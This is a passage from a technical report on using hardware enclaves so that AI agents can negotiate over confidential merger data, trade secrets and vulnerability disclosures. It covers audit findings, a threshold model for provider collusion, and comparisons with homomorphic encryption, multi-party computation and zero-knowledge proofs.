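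Strictly requiring the latest updates would help against software flaws, but it would also shut out honest participants who haven't yet received them. CyberLink faced this choice with PowerDVD, a film player that used SGX to keep Blu-ray decryption keys from customers. Few customers would update their firmware to watch a film, so CyberLink accepted outdated computers. The researchers who attacked Secret Network used Foreshadow, a four-year-old attack by that time, to extract the attestation key from one such computer. They then ran the player's code outside the enclave and received the disc keys.

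Some networks have reopened to new machines, partly by relying on a cloud company's signature. Secret Network now lets machines in Azure join without individual approval. Marlin Oyster describes open registration for operators who use Amazon's Nitro, where Amazon signs the attestation. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory to protect it from someone with physical access, so its users have to trust Amazon completely.

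Moving to large clouds also leaves fewer companies for a government to pressure. The essay on permissionless enclaves notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and bar the recipient from telling the customer. The number is weak evidence of a threat to enclaves, because handing over records is very different from helping to break into a customer's virtual machine. But a company that received a secret order to help with a break-in couldn't warn the two merging companies either.

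### Private AI services from large companies

Apple, Meta and Google use their servers for AI features that are too demanding for a phone, and they want to process personal data there without being able to read it. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute in a public log. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose measurements match the log, and outside researchers can examine the software in a virtual test environment. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Confer, from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, runs its AI chat in an enclave with the same aim.

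Meta's service summarises WhatsApp messages, which are otherwise encrypted all the way from sender to recipient. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential mode, the same kinds of hardware that a mediator might use. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes what the security company found before the launch. It reported 28 issues, eight of them serious. Four were these:

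| Mistake | What an attacker could do | Meta's correction |
|---|---|---|
| The program loaded settings after the measurement | Make it load malicious code with no change in the measurement | Strict checks on every setting |
| The measurement left out the tables in which the host describes the hardware | Invent a device that can read the enclave's memory | A boot program that verifies the tables |
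| The app trusted the firmware's own statement of its version | Pass off old, broken firmware as new | A check against AMD's certificate |
| The attestation contained no fresh random number | Break one enclave, then reuse its attestation and keys on a fake server | A number from each connection in the attestation |

None of these attacks requires a new flaw in AMD's chip. The last mistake was to omit a fresh nonce, one of the most basic parts of remote attestation. Without it, an attacker who briefly broke into one enclave could have collected messages from users anywhere for as long as the app accepted the old attestation.

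Before the launch, Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. It left eight minor ones unresolved and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features if developers pay close attention to such details, and it expects other projects to make the same mistakes. Testing with malicious inputs would have caught many of the issues. A small mediation company might not be able to afford an audit like this, but the two merging companies should ask for one.

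The problem with the hardware tables also affects ordinary cloud customers. Researchers at Edgeless Systems carried out a full attack of this kind on an SEV-SNP server. According to the essay on permissionless enclaves, in the first half of 2026 Google's confidential virtual machines received their tables through an unmeasured channel, and Google published no signed reference values for the tables. Anyone running a mediator on those machines would have to close this gap themselves.

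All of these services protect one user from one operator. The user supplies the messages and receives the summary, so it hardly matters if the summary reveals what was in them. In a merger it would matter, because the answer goes to the other side. Meta also writes and updates both the server's code and the app that checks it. Someone who already uses WhatsApp may accept that, but the seller in a merger would never let the buyer control both.

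### Negotiation between agents

As of October 2026, there seems to be no live service in which AI agents for rival principals negotiate over secrets inside an enclave. The closest are research prototypes. Duddu and He, for example, tested their mediator only on public texts, and Bottazzi and Park ran informal trials with a dating app and a board game.

There is no record yet of how often negotiations between AI agents in enclaves succeed, what users entrust to them or how people attack them when real money is at stake. BuilderNet is evidence that competitors will send valuable secrets to a shared enclave. But those secrets are small and short-lived, and traders can stop using BuilderNet after a day of losses, whereas a company that has shown a rival all its contracts cannot undo the disclosure.

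### Comparing the damage

The table compares the live systems with the merger mediator, which is still hypothetical.

| System | Who runs the hardware | How long the secret matters | What a break exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's contact discovery | Microsoft, for Signal | Years | Address books that phones send to the broken enclave |
| Secret Network | Many node operators | Years | All transactions under the stolen seed |
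| BuilderNet | Approved operators in approved clouds | Mostly seconds | Orders waiting for a block |
| WhatsApp's AI features | Meta | Years | Messages that users submit for processing |
| Merger mediator | A cloud company | Years | Both companies' books |

Signal and Secret Network both handle secrets that matter for years, but a break has different consequences for each. Signal's enclave doesn't need the address book after it answers a query, so an attacker who controls the enclave for a day gets that day's queries, though these may come from a great many people. Secret Network encrypts everything it stores under keys derived from one seed, so an attacker who steals the seed can also read past data.

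A merger mediator that holds the companies' financial records only in memory limits the damage from a break-in the same way Signal does. But an attacker who breaks in during the talks gets all the records, and replacing the keys afterwards wouldn't make them secret again. BuilderNet can recover from a break-in by changing its keys and operators because the previous day's orders no longer need to stay secret.

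No customer of these services is known to have lost secrets to an attack on the enclave, but this says little about whether any have. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a service's key, and victims would discover only one such theft in ten. After a period without any discovery, the chance of a theft is still

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

If victims discovered nine thefts in ten, the figure would fall to about 2%. Missing money is easy to discover, especially on a public blockchain, but a copied secret is harder to notice because its owner still has it. A buyer who had read the seller's accounts could offer slightly more than the seller's lowest acceptable price, and the seller would have no reason to suspect anything.

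## How valuable a secret an enclave can protect

In the bargaining model, the laboratory shows only as much of its recipe as the hardware can protect, a limit that Stephenson and colleagues call Φ. They assume that the principals spread the secret over enclaves at several cloud companies. Φ is then the highest value at which those companies gain nothing by stealing the secret together.

### Splitting a secret between clouds

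The principals can divide a secret so that any *k* of *n* enclaves can restore it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing. Suppose the secret is a price of 42, and any two of three enclaves should be able to recover it. The seller picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17, and gives enclave number *x* the value

42 + 17x mod 101

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The three enclaves receive 59, 76 and 93. The first two can subtract to get 76 − 59 = 17, and then 59 − 17 = 42. An enclave that has only 59 learns nothing, because every price from 0 to 100 fits that value with some choice of the random number. For *k* = 3, the seller uses a parabola instead of a line.

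Raising *k*, the number of enclaves required, makes the secret harder to steal but the session easier to interrupt. If any three of five enclaves are enough, thieves have to break three, and the session can continue even if two clouds fail. Requiring all five means thieves have to break every enclave, but any one host can stop the session by switching off its machine.

### The threshold

Let ω be the value of the secret, *p* the chance that someone detects a particular breach, and *C* what each provider loses if the theft comes to light. Stephenson and colleagues assume that exactly *k* providers collude and share the proceeds equally. If one detection is enough to expose them all, and detections are independent, they get away with it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Stealing doesn't pay if

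(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C

Solving for ω gives the threshold:

ω ≤ Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

For k = 3, p = 0.2 and C = 10, the chance of escaping detection is 0.8³ = 0.512, and Φ is 28.6.

The main text of the paper, dated February 2025, prints this formula but derives it from a different inequality:

(1 − pᵏ) × ω/k ≤ pᵏ × C

Under the inequality printed in *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the providers pay only if someone detects all *k* breaches. With the same numbers, the limit would be 0.24 instead of 28.6, and adding enclaves would make the secret less safe. The paper's appendix states the right condition, so the formula is correct and the error is only in the printed inequality. In mid-February 2026, the paper's public record still listed only the original version.

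The appendix also estimates Φ in dollars for five cloud companies, any three of which can restore the secret. Stephenson and colleagues set *p* at 0.5% and assume that conspiracies are easier to detect than separate thefts, so they raise the exponent from 3 to 3² = 9. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%, and Φ is 0.138 × *C*. To estimate *C*, they use a forecast of $15 billion a year in revenue from enclave services, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, which make the business worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion per company. The limit is therefore about $1.03 billion.

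They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is very sensitive to them. With independent detection, the limit falls to about $340 million. The figure for *C* also assumes that one discovered theft would destroy a company's whole enclave business. If it destroyed a tenth of that business, the limit would be $34 million. A technician who takes a bribe risks losing their job and going to prison, which deters much less than the loss of a business worth billions.

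### Putting the attacks into the formula

When *p* is small, Φ is roughly k² × p × C, so halving the chance of detection halves the value the enclaves can protect. The table again uses k = 3 and C = 10.

| Assumption | Φ |
|---|---|
| Each breach has a 20% chance of detection | 28.6 |
| Each breach has a 1% chance of detection | 0.9 |
| 1%, and one attacker carries out all three breaches and keeps everything | 0.3 |
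| 1%, and one breach is enough | 0.1 |
| Nobody can detect the breach | 0 |

Known attacks suggest that the lower rows are more realistic. A victim can't detect Fabricked, and Battering RAM leaves no trace. In a large data centre, colleagues, cameras and access records may still catch an intruder, so a 20% chance of detection isn't absurd there. The enclave itself adds little to that chance.

The formula also leaves out the cost of an attack, but this omission hardly matters any more. If each breach cost the provider $170,000, which is what equipment for eavesdropping on a memory bus used to cost, three breaches would raise Φ by about half a million dollars. At $1,000 each, they would raise it by about $3,000.

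Independence is the least plausible assumption, because thieves choose their method. If half of the available attacks carry a 39% risk of detection and the other half 1%, the average is 20%, but thieves who all choose from the second half face only 1% each. One method may also work on several manufacturers' chips. TEE.fail worked on both Intel's and AMD's because both encrypt memory deterministically, so splitting a secret between Intel and AMD machines helps less than it appears to.

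A stolen attestation key does even more damage. If the seller accepts any genuine Intel chip, a thief with one Intel key can pose as three enclaves and collect all three shares. If the thief extracted the key from their own server, nobody else was there to notice the breach, and no cloud company has anything to lose. The seller can restore some protection by sending each share only to a named chip that a cloud company has certified as its own.

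Splitting also protects the secret less once the agents start work, because a language model can't read a recipe from a single share. If one enclave puts the shares back together, breaking that enclave is enough to expose the recipe. Otherwise the enclaves have to compute on the shares jointly, using multi-party computation. Stephenson and colleagues envisage joint computation, but they include its cost only as an unspecified constant.

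### Time, interested operators and old sessions

Φ applies to a single theft at a single moment, but in practice the risk grows with the time a secret spends in the enclave. If a recipe is worth $50 million and the chance of a break-in is 2% each year, a one-week session carries a risk of about 0.04%, or an expected loss of $19,000. If the enclave stores the recipe for ten years and the recipe keeps its value, the risk is 18% and the expected loss is about $9 million. A secret that loses its value quickly, such as an order on BuilderNet, is much easier to protect.

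The formula assumes that the providers would steal the secret and share the proceeds, and that none of them is a party to the deal. A cloud company that is bidding for the seller doesn't have to find a customer for the secret or share the gain. It can use the secret to make a slightly better offer, which looks like ordinary business, so it is also less likely to be caught.

If one key protects the records of many sessions, their combined value must stay below Φ, because a single breach exposes them all. Suppose a mediation service keeps records of 200 negotiations under one long-term key, and each record is worth $5 million to a thief. A breach would then yield $1 billion. If Φ is $340 million, each record could be worth at most $1.7 million. A mediator can avoid this problem by using a new key for every session and keeping nothing afterwards, as long as nobody copied the secret during the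 session.

### Cryptography on the same task

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware, but a mediator has to read documents with a language model, and cryptography makes that slow. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation at a factor of 100 to 10,000. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check AI services, reports that PUMA, a system in which three parties compute jointly, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-word answer, or about 270 tokens, would take more than 22 hours.

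Enclaves are much faster. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software lost only about 1.5 to 3% of its speed on graphics processors. The loss is larger in some other set-ups. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on Nvidia's H100 and H200 is high for short inputs and small batches, because moving data in and out then takes up a larger share of the time. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that models running inside Intel TDX on a CPU alone were 14 times slower than on an unprotected graphics processor. Most of this slowdown came from the CPU itself, since an unprotected CPU was already 13 times slower.

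Cryptographic methods became much faster in 2026. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on an encrypted text of 128 tokens (about 100 words) in 366 seconds on one H100. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed 94.5 seconds for a text of that length on one H100, and 21.6 seconds on eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 processors. These times cover only reading the text. For writing an answer, *Cachemir* (2026) stores encrypted intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

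At 21.6 seconds per 100 words, processing a 100,000-word merger file would take about six hours, roughly as long as a person would need to read it. The real time would be longer, because some of a language model's computation grows faster than the length of the text. Companies that negotiate for months could still wait a few days, but they might object more to the model, which is small and dates from 2024.

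In the system that Fan and colleagues built, one client holds the key, encrypts its own text and decrypts the answer. In a merger, whichever company held the key could decrypt the other's files, so the companies would have to split the key and decrypt the answer together. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server couldn't read the files, but it could run a different calculation.

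With two-server computation, each company could run one of the servers. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) processed 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, an older model, in 5.1 seconds. The servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes of data and used up 65.7 gigabytes of key material, which someone must generate anew for each run. The method is secure only if the servers don't collude, which is a natural assumption for two companies with opposed interests. Whoever generates the keys must also not collude with either company, and both servers must follow the protocol. Ma and colleagues leave protection against cheating servers to later work.

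Zero-knowledge proofs can replace attestation, since they can show that a particular model produced an answer, but they don't replace the protected memory, because whoever computes the proof normally sees the data. They are also slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with room for only eight tokens. Proving 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation took 1,259 seconds. Running the model in the integer arithmetic that the proof needs took 97.4% of the total time, which puts the total at more than 13 hours. Someone who falsified only one part would have been caught about 2 or 3% of the time.

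In theory, indistinguishability obfuscation could hide a whole negotiating program without special hardware. Stephenson and colleagues consider the technique conceptually interesting but still largely theoretical.

### A person under contract

Merging companies can already hire a "clean team" of outside advisers, who read both sides' sensitive files and report only agreed conclusions. The threshold formula also applies to these advisers. If an adviser who betrayed a client would lose $10 million in earnings and damages if caught, and had a 30% chance of being caught, then Φ = 10 × 0.3/0.7, or about $4.3 million.

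This is far below the estimates for cloud companies, but the comparison leaves out some advantages of using an adviser. If a secret leaks and only one adviser has seen it, the owner knows whom to suspect, whereas a leak from an enclave could have come from the cloud company, a chip's firmware or the mediator's own code. The adviser's firm can also carry insurance, which compensates the victim even if it didn't deter the thief. An experienced adviser may well also understand the two businesses better than a small language model does.

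On the other hand, an adviser can't forget the files and may work for a competitor next year. Advisers are also too slow and expensive for thousands of small negotiations between agents, such as when a supplier wants to compare 5,000 confidential quotes.

### Combining the methods

Enclaves and contracts work well together. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes privacy designs for institutions, recommends limiting trust in the hardware by using non-disclosure agreements, audit rights and attestation logs, and by spreading enclaves across different operators. In the formula, audits and logs raise *p*, and contractual penalties raise *C*.

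Multi-party computation can also run between enclaves. The attested code makes it harder for either side to depart from the protocol, whereas Ma and colleagues otherwise have to assume that both sides follow it. The computation is still slow.

*SpliTEE* gives up some secrecy for speed. The enclave does part of the model's work and sends the rest, with random noise added, to an unprotected graphics processor. Generating 800 tokens this way took at most 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 in TDX. But in one version each token has a privacy loss ε of 1, so the loss adds up over a long contract, as it did over the rounds of Rani's simulated negotiations.

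### A price negotiation

In the merger described earlier, the seller would accept $42 million, the buyer would pay up to $60 million, and the program sets the price halfway, at $51 million. A buyer who knew the seller's limit could offer just over $42 million and save almost $9 million. The limit is worth little to anyone else, and it is worth nothing once the two sides sign.

If the two companies only need to compare two numbers, they can use multi-party computation on their own computers instead of an enclave, with a protocol that withstands cheating. They then don't have to trust an outside operator.

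If the two companies' agents will negotiate terms and conditions in words, a single enclave at a large cloud company is a reasonable choice. With a 0.5% chance of detection and $7.5 billion to lose, the cloud company has a Φ (the value a secret must exceed before stealing it is worth the risk) of about $38 million, well above the $9 million at stake. The weak point is a bribed employee. An employee who would lose $5 million if caught, with a 1% chance of detection, has a Φ of only $50,000. But if reaching the server takes three people, and each has a 20% chance of being caught, Φ rises to about $14 million. The two companies should ask how many people it takes to open a server or change its firmware, and who checks the records.

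### A trade secret

The alloy recipe is harder to protect because a rival could use it for decades and it is worth $50 million. Even on generous assumptions, one cloud company's reputation would protect a secret worth only up to $38 million. Spreading the recipe over several clouds doesn't help while the buyer's agent is reading it.

The laboratory can instead put less at risk. In a first session, the enclave sees only the test results and the engine maker's requirements, and reports whether they match. If they do, both sides sign a contract with a deposit. The recipe enters an enclave on an inspected chip only after that, and stays there for an hour rather than months. The laboratory can also withhold the temperature of the last step until the engine maker has paid, if a metallurgist couldn't guess it from the rest of the recipe.

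A recipe of 2,000 words is short enough for homomorphic encryption. Reading it would take a little over seven minutes on eight processors at the speed reported by You et al. The engine maker probably wouldn't trust an 8-billion-parameter model to judge a metal, but that will matter less if encrypted inference reaches larger models.

If the deal succeeds, the recipe moves to the engine maker's ordinary computers and stays there for years. The laboratory's contract should cover how the engine maker protects the recipe, because a leak is more likely there than in an hour-long enclave session.

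### A security vulnerability

A researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital database faces a clear case of Arrow's problem, because the software's maker can fix the flaw without paying once the researcher reveals it. An enclave suits this sale in some ways. It can run the attack on a copy of the database and report whether it works, but it could not test the alloy this way. The test may take only minutes, and the secret loses most of its value once hospitals install the fix.

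A criminal might pay $2 million for a flaw that could cost hospitals $500 million. Φ depends only on the thief's gain, not on the victims' losses, so a secret can be below the threshold and still be too dangerous to expose. Other attackers can also learn which product to examine just from the news that the researcher and the maker are talking.

A cloud company's possible losses don't deter an intelligence agency, and a company that obeys a secret order may lose nothing, in which case Φ is zero. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a government could give orders to both the cloud company and the chip manufacturer, which probably keeps the chips' root keys. The essay calls this speculative. IPTF advises against using enclaves at all if the threats include a state with physical access.

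For such a flaw, a zero-knowledge proof may be the better tool. The researcher can state exactly what is to be proved, that some input gives an outsider control of a particular program. Because only the researcher has a secret, they can compute the proof on their own computer without showing the flaw to anyone. They still need a contract or an escrow to get paid. If the flaw is in AMD's firmware, the researcher shouldn't offer it to AMD inside an AMD enclave, because AMD would hold the root keys that the attestation depends on.
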